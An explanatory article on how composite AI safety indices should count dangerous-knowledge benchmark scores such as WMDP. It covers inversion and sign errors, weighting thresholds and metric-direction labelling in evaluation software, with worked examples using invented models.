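# Dangerous-knowledge scores in composite AI safety indices: inverted, omitted or added with the wrong sign

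## What hazard-knowledge scores and composite safety indices measure

AI safety benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to many language models under the same conditions. Some measure how much a model knows about biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Others measure how a model behaves, such as how often it refuses to help with such weapons. An organisation that wants to rank models by safety can combine several benchmark scores into one number, called a composite index. It must then decide how a high score for dangerous knowledge should affect the total.

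Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and modify), with twelve others, including Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Beam scored 61% on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens and 52% on a set of virology questions, while Kimi K3 scored 60% and 50.5%. Beam also refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Anyone ranking the two models on safety has to decide whether Beam's slightly higher knowledge scores count in its favor, count against it or do not count.

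The two models differ by only one question on the 100-question knowledge test, and Kimi K3 scored higher than Beam on general molecular biology (59.3% against 48.5%) and on chemistry relevant to weapons (77% against 62.4%). Their refusal rates are so far apart that how an index counts hazard knowledge would hardly affect their order, but it can reverse the ranking of models that behave more alike.

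### Tests of hazardous knowledge

A hazard-knowledge score is a model's accuracy on questions whose answers could help someone cause serious harm. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published one such test, the free Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers began from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through. The cybersecurity questions, for example, follow an attack from scouting the target to keeping control of a compromised machine.

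The chemistry part has 408 questions, which leaves 3,260 for biosecurity and cybersecurity. The appendix to the WMDP paper still lists an older, higher total of 4,157. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers removed some cybersecurity questions in April 2024 because they were too long, and some biosecurity questions because they had too little dual-use potential, meaning usefulness for both harm and legitimate work.

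Every WMDP question offers four options, so a model that guesses at random will get about 25% right. Scores are easier to interpret when measured from this chance floor than from zero. Beam's 62.4% on the chemistry part covers about half the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and Kimi K3's 77% covers about 69% of it. Older models had already scored well above human experts on the test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports a score of around 87% for OpenAI's o1, against an expert baseline of 60%.

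Li and colleagues called their benchmark a proxy because it tests knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of what they considered dangerous. A public set of truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers. They dropped any question that a domain expert flagged as sensitive and had lawyers check the set against US export controls. In their reading, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be safe because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right sequence. The second point is weaker now than it was in 2024. When Reflection AI set thirteen open-weight models ten multi-step DNA-design tasks, eleven of the models solved every task at least once in three attempts.

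WMDP also leans towards theory. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers the practical advice a researcher might otherwise get from a senior colleague. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety and describes the process in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and the team discarded any that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio has since released a second version with 279 questions. On the 107 that need no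 image, experts scored 21.1% and the best of Reflection AI's thirteen models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

These percentages are not comparable with WMDP's. In the format Reflection AI used, a VCT question lists between four and ten statements, and a model earns the point only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A model that chose each statement by coin toss would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand. Random guessing would therefore score close to zero, so 52% on VCT is much further above chance than 52% on WMDP.

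A high VCT score does not show that a model is dangerous. SecureBio states that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se" because it covers standard techniques that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and the team left out material it judged too hazardous. SecureBio still treats expert-level scores as grounds for precaution, and advises that publicly available models should not give expert guidance on the methods best suited to causing mass harm. xAI added safeguards to its systems as a result of the VCT paper, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 52 an expert virology benchmark*.

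There is still little evidence on how far test knowledge turns into usable help. Reflection AI gave twenty people without scientific training five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Both models score about twice the human-expert reference on pathogen questions, but the expert grader gave the median plan in each group zero points. Kimi K3's group had the higher mean, 6.6 against 0.4, but one participant accounted for about 85% of that group's total. The results do not distinguish the two models, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Still, it gives some reason not to treat a knowledge score as a direct measure of what a novice could do with a model's help.

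Refusals can also lower a knowledge score. On VCT, Reflection AI marks any response that does not match the answer key as wrong, including refusals, so a cautious model may appear to know less than it does. The company's WMDP run avoids this problem because the testers take as the answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, so the model cannot refuse. On another biology test, where the testers did count refusals, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and excluding those raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. This distortion of about two points is modest, but it would be larger for models that refuse more often.

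### Protective scores

A protective score measures safe behaviour, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The simplest is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Beam's 64.6% refusal rate comes from BioTIER, a SecureBio benchmark with 398 high-risk biology requests. Three language models vote on whether each response is a refusal, which includes responses that offer only general background or safer alternatives. Because a model that refused everything would score 100%, the benchmark also includes 144 harmless scientific questions. Beam responded appropriately to 97.2% of them.

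Jailbreaks are prompts meant to defeat refusals, for example by disguising a request in a code or wrapping it in a role play. Testers commonly report the attack success rate, on which lower is safer, so an index maker must subtract it from one before using it as a protective score. Resisting jailbreaks is harder than refusing direct requests, so a good refusal rate does not show that a model can resist them. Reflection AI cautions that its BioTIER results, which rest on single messages, do not establish that Beam would resist someone who adapts over several turns.

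In a test of honesty under pressure, the tester first establishes what a model will state when nothing is at stake, then gives it a reason to state the opposite, such as an instruction from an employer who would benefit from a lie. The score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie.

Protective scores are proxies too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, which treat every kind of harmful request as equally common. To correct for this, they take each kind of request and multiply the share that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations in which such requests occur. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had similar refusal rates for test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity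 (95.1%). After the correction, the estimated exposure to hateful or toxic answers is about six times the exposure to harmful answers about self-harm.

### How an index turns scores into a ranking

Whoever builds a composite safety index must choose the metrics, decide whether a higher score on each counts as more or less safe, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. Any of these choices can raise or lower a model's ranking.

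The choice of metrics already involves judgement. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a paper on a content-safety model, reports one average over four core risk categories and leaves out spam because its labels are more ambiguous.

A metric's direction is whether a higher value counts as better or worse in the index. For most benchmarks the direction is obvious, because they measure skill and more skill is better. Yu and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks differ because they assess a potential to cause harm. Their example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-2 from 2019 and the much later GPT-5. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but it may be worse on a safety measure because it could produce harmful outputs, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 cannot. The example shows that ability does not determine the direction of a safety metric, but not that GPT-2 is the better model to deploy or that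 an index should ignore any safeguards GPT-5 has.

In their results table, Li and colleagues marked WMDP with a downward arrow, meaning lower scores are better, and the tests of general ability with upward arrows. They were testing unlearning, a way of making a trained model lose selected knowledge. The direction is not always stated where the benchmark is reused. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, part of an open-source collection of AI tests, lists the benchmark under "Safeguards" and scores it by simple accuracy. Neither the label nor the scoring is wrong on its own, but someone who averaged the tests in that category, assuming that higher always means safer, would be rewarding models for hazardous knowledge.

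Putting scores on one scale requires accounting for guessing. A model that knows nothing about the material still scores about 25% on WMDP by guessing, whereas a model that never refuses scores 0 on a refusal test. One remedy is to replace accuracy h with (h − 0.25) / 0.75, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

Weights then determine how much each score counts, and equal weighting is also a choice. If an equally weighted index lists WMDP's three subjects as separate entries beside a single refusal rate, hazardous knowledge makes up three quarters of the total weight, perhaps unintentionally.

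The usual way to combine the results is a weighted average. Averages allow compensation: a good score on one test can cancel a bad score on another. The developers in *Yuvion LLM*, who use plain averages, advise readers to look at them together with the scores on each benchmark. Multiplication behaves differently. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, rates the harmfulness of a single response as

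S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not, and E and N, each from 1 to 4, rate how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. An answer to a request of the highest severity, with E = 4 and N = 3, scores 5 × 1 × 7/8, or about 4.4. If the model refuses, the score is zero however severe the request, which no average of the same ratings would guarantee.

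### Five conventions, and what counts as an error

The rule that an index follows for hazard-knowledge scores is its convention. Index makers have five to choose from:

- They can add the score as it stands, so that more hazardous knowledge raises the total.
- They can omit it and build the index from protective scores alone.
- They can invert it, for example by replacing h with 1 − h, so that more hazardous knowledge lowers the total.
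- They can combine it with safeguards, so that knowledge counts against a model only to the extent that its safeguards fail to contain it.
- They can report it separately, next to the index or in place of one.

Reasonable people disagree about which of these is best, but a sign error is a mistake. It occurs when a score enters an index in the direction opposite to what the index claims to measure. Checking for one doesn't require a view about biology or risk. The check is to raise the hazard-knowledge score while holding every protective score fixed, then compare the direction the total moves with the index's stated aim. Suppose a leaderboard's maintainers describe it as a measure of resistance to misuse and compute it as (p + h) / 2, where p is the refusal rate and h is WMDP accuracy. Each additional point of WMDP accuracy then raises a model's score for resistance to misuse by half a point.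 This contradicts the maintainers' description, so they would have to change either the description or the formula.

The same formula may be defensible if the index has a different stated purpose. If the maintainers wrote that they were ranking models for vetted biosecurity laboratories, where staff need a knowledgeable assistant that still refuses harmful requests, then adding h would be a declared convention and not an error. Critics could still object to that purpose or argue that WMDP is a poor measure for it.

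Many cases will be less clear, because "safety" is a loose word and an index page may not state the index's purpose any other way. A reader can look for indirect evidence of what the makers meant, such as a note that higher totals indicate lower risk, or a downward arrow beside WMDP in a table whose average adds the score without inverting it. If there is no such evidence, it is fair to call the treatment of the score an undocumented choice.

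## How the sign of one score changes a ranking

The way an index treats hazard knowledge matters most when it changes the ranking of the models. The table shows three invented models, each with a protective average p and a hazard score h from a four-option test. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the index weights them equally.

| Invented model | p | h | Add: (p + h)/2 | Omit: p | Invert: (p + 1 − h)/2 | Risk: h(1 − p), lower is safer | Risk, with h measured from the chance floor |
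|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| Order, safest first | | | A, B, C | A, B, C | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B |

Model A has the highest dangerous-knowledge score (h) and the best safeguards, while C has the lowest h and the weakest safeguards. Adding h and omitting it both give the order A, B, C. Inverting h changes A's score from 0.85 to 0.15, which lowers its total to 0.525, and the order becomes C, B, A.

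The risk formula treats p as a refusal rate and multiplies a model's dangerous-knowledge score by 1 − p, the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards. A has a knowledge score of 0.85 and lets through 10% of requests, so its risk is 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085. C lets through 40%, but its knowledge score is only 0.30, so its risk is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. B ranks last, at 0.60 × 0.24 = 0.144, because its knowledge score is twice C's and it still lets through 24% of requests.

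The last column applies the same formula to h measured from the chance floor, (h − 0.25)/0.75. C's accuracy of 30% is only five points above guessing, so its rescaled score is 0.067. Its risk falls to 0.027, and it moves from second place to first. A's risk hardly changes. The location of zero matters much more in a product than in an average, where the rescaling shifts every total by the same amount and stretches the hazard gaps by a third. In this example, the added and inverted rankings stay the same.

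The same six numbers have now produced four of the six possible orders.

### A rule for any pair of models

Whether the sign of h matters for two models depends on two gaps. Call the models i and j, and let the index give weight a to the protective average and weight b to the hazard score. Then define

P = a(pᵢ − pⱼ)

H = b(hᵢ − hⱼ)

If the index adds the hazard score, model i leads model j by P + H. If it inverts the score, the hazard part of the lead is b(1 − hᵢ) − b(1 − hⱼ), which equals −H, so model i leads by P − H. If it omits the score, the order depends on P alone.

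Adding and inverting rank the pair differently when one of P + H and P − H is positive and the other negative. Their product, P² − H², is then below zero, which happens exactly when |H| is larger than |P|. In words, the sign matters when the weighted gap in hazard knowledge exceeds the weighted gap in protection. When the protective gap is larger, adding, omitting and inverting all give the same order. (If the two gaps are equal, either adding or inverting produces a tie.)

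When two models differ more in dangerous knowledge than in protection, omitting the knowledge score gives the same ranking as adding it if the better-protected model knows more, and the same ranking as inverting it if that model knows less.

For A and B, P is 0.07 and H is 0.125. For B and C, they are 0.08 and 0.15, and for A and C, they are 0.15 and 0.275. The hazard gap, H, is larger than P in all three cases, so inversion reverses the order of every pair.

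The result depends on the weights. If hazard knowledge has weight w and protection has the rest, the sign matters for a pair when

w > |pᵢ − pⱼ| / (|pᵢ − pⱼ| + |hᵢ − hⱼ|)

In an inverted index, B and C would swap places if hazard knowledge had more than 34.8% of the weight, A and C above 35.3%, and A and B above 35.9%. The index would therefore still rank the models A, B, C if the weight were below 34.8%, and would rank them C, B, A if it were above 35.9%.

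In a large index the weight is often much smaller. If an index has ten equally weighted metrics and only one measures hazard knowledge, the gap in h between two models must be more than nine times the gap in their protective averages to affect their order. A 25-point lead in hazard knowledge, such as A has over B, can therefore affect the order only if the protective averages are less than 2.8 points apart. So a sign error in one metric out of ten will usually reorder models with similar scores and leave the top and bottom of the table unchanged.

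The rule also gives a weight threshold for the earlier comparison of Beam and Kimi K3. Beam's refusal rate is at least 28.7 points higher, and Kimi K3 scores 14.6 points higher on weapons-relevant chemistry. An index that added these two scores would rank Kimi K3 above Beam only if chemistry had more than about 66% of the weight.

### Why a wrong sign is easy to miss

Suppose the more capable models on a leaderboard refuse more harmful requests and also score higher on tests of weapons knowledge, as A does compared with B, and B compared with C. P and H then have the same sign for every pair, so adding the hazard score gives the same order as the protective scores alone. The most capable models rank first, and a maintainer checking the table sees nothing odd. If the index is meant to fall as hazard knowledge rises, the correct version looks like a bug because it puts C, the least capable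 model, first.

Standard robustness tests may not reveal a wrong sign. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests including and excluding individual indicators to see how far the results move. For the invented models, this means comparing P + H with P. When both gaps have the same sign, dropping the hazard score cannot change the winner of any pair, however large H is, so the ranking would look perfectly stable. Correcting the sign changes the lead to P − H, a shift twice as large as the one from omission, and only that comparison reveals the problem.

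Statistics that measure agreement between metrics can also mislead. Cronbach's alpha, for example, measures how strongly the parts of an index rise and fall together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. For the three invented models, p and h have a correlation above 0.999. With both on a common scale, alpha is almost 1 if the index adds h and below 0 if it inverts h, so an analyst who relied on alpha might undo a correct inversion.

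Whether an indicator has the right sign depends on what the index is for, so a positive or negative correlation with the rest of the index doesn't settle it. The OECD handbook's running example, the Technology Achievement Index, scores countries on eight indicators, including patents, internet hosts and years of schooling. Across 23 countries, the share of exports that use high or medium technology has a correlation of −0.108 with the rest of the index, and removing it would raise Cronbach's alpha from 0.70 to 0.77. The index still counts such exports in a country's favour, as evidence that recent innovations have spread.

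The check described earlier, raising h while holding p fixed, avoids these problems because it tests the formula directly. Its result doesn't depend on how real models happen to score.

### Other ways of combining the scores

Many indices do more than average raw scores, and each method handles a change of sign differently.

**Z-scores.** A z-score measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below the group average. Replacing h with 1 − h only changes the sign of each hazard z-score, so inversion is easy. But standardising also changes how much each metric counts. Hazard scores vary nearly twice as much as protective averages among the invented models (standard deviations of 0.225 and 0.123), so dividing by the standard deviation reduces the hazard score's influence. Equal weights on the z-scores are equivalent to a hazard weight of about 35.3% on the raw scores, which falls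 inside the narrow band where the order changes. The inverted totals are 0.0053 for A, 0.0045 for C and −0.0099 for B. C had a clear lead before standardising, but A is now ahead by 0.0008.

Min-max scaling sets the lowest score on each metric to 0 and the highest to 1. After inversion, A and C tie at exactly 0.5, because each is best on one metric and worst on the other, and B gets 0.494.

**Mean win rate** is the share of other models that a given model beats on each metric, averaged across metrics, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If a model beats a share w of the others on a metric and there are no ties, reversing the metric changes that share to 1 − w. The OECD handbook describes a related system of pairwise comparisons in which any two countries' scores against each other add up to 1, with ties counting as half a win.

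Model A beats both rivals on each of the two metrics, B beats only C, and C beats neither. If the hazard-knowledge score is added without inversion, their mean win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0. If it is inverted, all three models have a mean of 0.5. In an index with m metrics, inverting one changes a model's mean win rate by (1 − 2w)/m, where w is the model's win rate on that metric before inversion. With ten metrics, the model that led on hazard knowledge loses 0.1, the model that came last gains 0.1, and a model in the middle keeps the same mean.

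Win rates also depend on which models are compared. The OECD handbook gives an example with the Borda count, which awards one point for each rival beaten and so produces the same order as a mean win rate. Four countries score 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. Removing the last one changes the other totals to 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order. A leaderboard that uses win rates can therefore change order when a weak model is removed, even if no score changes sign. When looking for a sign error by comparing two editions of a table, it helps to check first that both contain the same models.

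The **geometric mean** of two scores is the square root of their product. Low scores count for more in it than in an ordinary average. The OECD handbook compares a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to a country with four scores of 6. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

Inversion turns a very high hazard score into a very low component, so the geometric mean penalises it heavily. The square root of p(1 − h) is 0.65 for C, 0.55 for B and 0.37 for A. The order is the same as for the inverted average, but A is much further behind. A model that answered every hazard question correctly would score zero even if it refused every harmful request, so this formula is unsuitable if excellent safeguards are meant to make up for dangerous knowledge.

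The pairwise rule does not hold exactly for a geometric mean either. The logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms, and the gap between two models in log(1 − h) is generally not the negative of their gap in log h. Omitting the score is therefore no longer midway between adding and inverting it.

**Principal components analysis** derives the weights from the data. The first principal component is the weighted combination of standardised metrics along which the models differ most. Reversing the sign of every weight spreads the models out just as far, so the overall sign that software returns is arbitrary.

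In the OECD handbook's analysis of the Technology Achievement Index, the first component accounts for 41.9% of the variation among countries. Seven of the eight indicators correlate negatively with this component, including internet hosts (loading −0.92) and electricity use (−0.91). Ranking countries from high to low on it would therefore put poorly connected countries near the top.

Inverting h before the analysis does not solve the problem, because the loading on the hazard score changes sign to compensate and each model's position on the component stays the same. The first component ranks the invented models either A, B, C or C, B, A, whether or not the analyst inverted h. If the analyst chooses the version in which protection counts positively, hazard knowledge also counts positively.

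The handbook also sets out a procedure that uses squared loadings as weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the weights neither undo an earlier inversion nor correct a missing one.

### Making the ideal value explicit

One scoring method requires its designer to write down what a perfect model would look like. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, ranked 26 language models from 14 organisations by combining a safety score x with a performance score y. They considered three formulas:

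- simple average: (x + y)/2
- root mean square: √((x² + y²)/2)
- distance to the optimal score: 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2)

The third formula measures how far a model is from the point (1, 1), where both scores are perfect. Li, Han and colleagues chose it to reward developers for improving safety and performance together. A model with scores of 1 and 0.5 has the same simple average as a model with 0.75 on both. The root mean square ranks the uneven model higher, by 0.79 to 0.75, while the distance formula ranks the balanced one higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

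Libra-Leaderboard's performance score represents general capability, for which 1 is a natural ideal. If h replaces y in the formula, the designer has to decide what the ideal hazard score is. With an ideal of 1, the invented models A, B and C score 0.87, 0.67 and 0.43. With an ideal of 0, they score 0.39, 0.54 and 0.65, which reverses the ranking. Setting the ideal at the chance floor of 0.25 keeps the reversed order but brings B (0.70) close to C (0.71).

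The ideal can also be somewhere in between. A teaching laboratory, for example, might want an assistant with competent but not expert knowledge and set the ideal h at 0.60. B then comes first with 0.83, ahead of A with 0.81 and C with 0.65. No weighted average of p and h can put B first, whether it adds h or inverts it.

Choosing the wrong ideal would seriously distort the total, because the distance formula gives the largest reward for improving whichever score is furthest from its ideal. If the designer left the ideal for h at 1, C would be 0.70 short on hazard knowledge and 0.40 short on protection. A small gain in hazard knowledge would then raise C's total 1.75 times as much as an equal gain in protection. The formula's advantage is that anyone who read it would see this mistake, whereas a missing "1 −" in an average is easier to overlook.

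The ideal point covers only the two scores that enter the final formula. Libra-Leaderboard's safety score is an average over up to 57 tasks, and each task also needs the right direction. The four leading models have safety averages of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. Giving one task the wrong sign could reverse the order of two neighbouring models if the higher-ranked one led by about 29 points or more on that task.

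### What official guidance says about direction

Country rankings regularly combine indicators that point in opposite directions. Higher income per person usually counts in a country's favour, and higher unemployment counts against it. The OECD handbook nonetheless gives no explicit rule for reversing an indicator, and mostly assumes that this has already been done. One weighting method it describes assumes that a higher value is better for the country, and its account of pairwise comparison assumes the same "for simplicity's sake". It lists nine ways of putting indicators on a common scale without explaining when to reverse an indicator.

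Even the example with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 omits this step. Its four indicators are inequality, environmental degradation, income per person and unemployment. Lower is better for three of these, so the comparison makes sense only if higher scores on them already mean less inequality, less environmental damage and lower unemployment. The handbook's list of choices to vary in a robustness test covers the selection of indicators, data errors, missing values, scaling, weights and the method of combination, but it also omits direction.

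The handbook's general requirements still apply. They call for index makers to define what they are measuring before they choose indicators, and to document and explain each later step. An AI safety index that includes WMDP accuracy without stating whether a higher score is better would not meet these requirements.

The European Commission's *10 Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators and Scoreboards* includes the missing rule as its fourth step, under which index makers should adjust the direction of indicators so that higher scores mean "better performance in the concept being measured". The Commission's *Toolkit* page, last updated in December 2025, offers both this guide and the older handbook.

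Under this rule, h needs inverting in an index of resistance to misuse, but not in one of usefulness to vetted biosecurity laboratories.

The rule treats each indicator separately, so it is harder to apply to the risk formula, h(1 − p). Ten more points of hazard knowledge add 0.04 to C's risk, 0.01 to A's, and nothing to the risk of a model that refuses every harmful request. The index maker can give the final risk figure a direction, but reversing h first and averaging it with p will not reproduce the formula.

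## When a higher hazard-knowledge score is counted as good

A safety index can have a good reason to reward knowledge of dangerous subjects, because some of that knowledge protects people. It can also reward such knowledge by accident. Most benchmarking software and ranking pages are designed for tests of skill, where a higher score is better, and someone can add a test of weapons knowledge without reversing its scoring.

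### Knowledge that prevents accidents

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests language models on safety in scientific laboratories, using multiple-choice questions and realistic scenarios. It names DeepSeek-R1 as the safest model to use in a laboratory because it consistently placed in the top two on both kinds of question. Treating a higher score as safer suits this purpose, because a chemist who asks a model how to store two substances could have an accident if the model doesn't know they react with each other.

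WMDP is about misuse, where a better-informed model is more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. But the subject of a question does not always show whether misuse is the danger. LatticeFlow AI's *Harmful Knowledge* evaluation, which covers the same three subjects as WMDP, includes a sample question about how much hydrogen cyanide is dangerous to someone exposed for about a minute. A laboratory safety officer needs that answer too. Another sample question asks what type of flaw affects a named piece of network software, which matters to the staff who have to patch it as well as to attackers.

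An index maker has to decide which harms the index covers. An index that covers both accidents and misuse can consistently add a laboratory-safety score and invert a weapons-knowledge score.

An index that counts protective knowledge as a plus has the sign right, but it can still overstate how safe a model is. No model in *LabSafety Bench* passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards in realistic scenarios, and larger or newer models were not reliably better at reasoning about laboratory safety. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that process images as well as text. Models with high multiple-choice accuracy often did less well on more open questions, where they had to use what they could see in the laboratory to plan safe actions. The models also consistently underestimated the most severe hazards.

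R-Judge is a similar case for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The model being tested judges whether each of 571 records of agents at work is unsafe. Better judgement counts as safer because a developer could use the model to check other agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.71 across 20 models between R-Judge's balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records) and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. An index that adds this kind of score may therefore reward general ability along with safety.

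### How software records direction

EleutherAI, a research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks. Li and colleagues used version 0.4.2 for their WMDP evaluations, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. Each test in the program has a configuration file where a contributor can list metrics and give each one a "higher_is_better" setting. The program's tutorial, *Your First Task*, sets this to true for a mathematics test. The tutorial's complete example of a multiple-choice test lists no metrics, so it has no direction setting.

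lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* allows that omission, since the list of metrics is optional and no setting is dedicated to tests of dangerous knowledge. Contributors could use the general-purpose tags or metadata to mark such tests, but they would have to think of it themselves.

A copy of the program's MMLU template on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, sets "higher_is_better" to true for accuracy. MMLU has the same four-option format as WMDP, so its template would be a natural starting point for a WMDP task. EleutherAI's own WMDP configuration may have the same value, but this is unconfirmed. A copy of the README for the program's WMDP tasks lists the three subjects and their question counts but doesn't state whether higher or lower scores are better.

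A value of true may be correct, since it may only mean that higher accuracy is a better result on the quiz. The error comes when someone takes it to mean that a higher score is safer and averages the score with others. The program's configuration for MMLU shows how easily this could happen. It combines the subject scores by naming the tasks, choosing accuracy as the metric and weighting by the number of questions, but none of these lines gives a direction for an individual task.

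Suppose someone used the same structure to combine WMDP with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on which correct answers are the safe ones. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, list 11,435 questions for SafetyBench. WMDP has 3,668, so it would have about 24% of the weight, and a model that gained ten points of WMDP accuracy would gain 2.4 points on the combined "safety" score. Spagliardi and colleagues analyse the two tests separately. They avoid this problem by coding every response as safe or unsafe, and they note that a correct WMDP answer counts as unsafe.

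The WMDP page of Inspect Evals likewise gives no direction, although it includes commands for running all three subject tests together.

HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University, has a safety leaderboard that includes SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. A judge model rates each response. According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, which republishes the individual results, 1 is the best score and 0 the worst. These ratings can be averaged directly with other scores where higher means safer, but WMDP accuracy can't, because 1 is its worst value on a misuse index.

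### Ranking pages that put the highest score first

LLM Stats, a general benchmark site, uses its usual format for WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge. Its *WMDP* page reports that xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking "leads" with a score of 0.840. The page also describes WMDP as a measure of a model's capacity to help malicious actors make or use weapons, so by that description the leader is the most dangerous model listed. Grok-4.1 Thinking is also the only model listed, and xAI reported the score itself.

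The usual highest-first order is more misleading when a table compares unlearning methods, which are meant to remove knowledge and so lower the hazard-knowledge score. A reader who took two of Wizwand's tables as rankings of these methods would conclude that leaving a model unmodified works best. *Knowledge Unlearning on WMDP (Bio and Cyber Domains)* starts with an entry labelled "before unlearning", which has 75.9% on biology, and the last of its 26 entries has 32.8%. *Machine Unlearning on WMDP average of biology and cyber* starts with two unmodified base models at 0.557 and 0.544 and ends with an entry at exactly 0.25, the score expected from guessing.

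The results table in Hugging Face's *LLM GAT* avoids this with direction arrows like those Li and colleagues used. It also has a separate unlearning score, on which higher is better. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct model has the highest WMDP accuracy, 0.70, and an unlearning score of 0. The RR method has the best unlearning score, 0.96, and lowers WMDP accuracy to 0.26.

Sorting that table from lowest to highest WMDP accuracy would not give a good ranking either. The Grad Diff method has an accuracy of 0.25, slightly lower than RR's, but its unlearning score is only 0.17. It damaged the model so badly that the model's score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

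In its *Benchmark Spotlight*, the AI evaluation company LayerLens reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 both scored above 70% on WMDP, and cautioned that higher accuracy is not necessarily better. The warning is right, but the explanation is weaker because LayerLens treats a high score as a sign that a model lacks guardrails. A model could answer every WMDP question correctly and still refuse to help with an attack. LayerLens also wrongly lists nuclear weapons among the test's subjects and leaves out chemistry.

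These pages can mislead readers about which model or method is best, but none of them adds WMDP to a safety total, so they are not examples of a sign error in a composite index.

### Composite indices: no confirmed case

A short search found no published safety or trustworthiness index that adds WMDP accuracy, or a similar score, when its stated aim calls for inverting it. That is weak evidence that no such index exists. Adding the score often ranks models in the same order as omitting it, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time. If an index published its total without the formula, readers could not detect the error from the total.

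The search did find an average with the correct sign, in *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI. This safety average combines ten benchmarks, most of which test refusal or resistance to jailbreaks. For WMDP, the developers use the error rate, 1 − h, so that a higher value always means a safer result. They test each model on 734 WMDP questions, about a fifth of the benchmark.

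Anyone who reuses these results still has to be careful not to invert the scores a second time. The accompanying text explains the inversion, but the tables label the row "WMDP" with no arrow beside it. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has a value of 24.0, which means it answered 76% of the questions correctly. Someone who mistook 24.0 for accuracy and inverted it would enter 76 in their own index. The two inversions would cancel out, so more hazardous knowledge would raise the index score even though the formula contains the correct "1 −".

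The value of 24.0 suggests that the score is not an accuracy, since 24.0% accuracy would mean that a strong model did no better than guessing. But most values in the tables are between 30 and 55, which would look plausible as accuracies. If the ten benchmarks have equal weight, the mistake would raise Qwen 3 32B's average by 5.2 points.

*Olmo 3*'s version of the test counts an answer as correct only if the model states it clearly in the required format. A model that knows the answer but formats it badly therefore gets a higher safety score, and so does one that refuses to answer. The published error rates do not separate these cases from a lack of knowledge.

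### Labelling the direction of every metric

The simplest protection is to record with each score whether higher or lower is better. EvalEval, a group that studies AI evaluation, has published a format for sharing results on Hugging Face that requires a true-or-false "lower_is_better" entry for every metric. beam's *Metric cards*, from a benchmarking tool that shares its name with Reflection AI's model, also declare each metric's direction, which the software uses to rank results. evaluma's *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, a software tutorial, explains that such labels are needed because an ordinary average counts a large value as good even when the metric measures error.

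A required label prevents people from forgetting to specify the direction, but they can still get it wrong. If a contributor copies the MMLU settings into a WMDP file, the file will have a valid label with the wrong value, so someone who knows the purpose of the index has to check the value.

The label also needs to give both the stored quantity and its direction, for example "WMDP error rate, higher is safer". Lower is better for WMDP accuracy in a misuse index, but *Olmo 3* uses error rates, for which higher is better.

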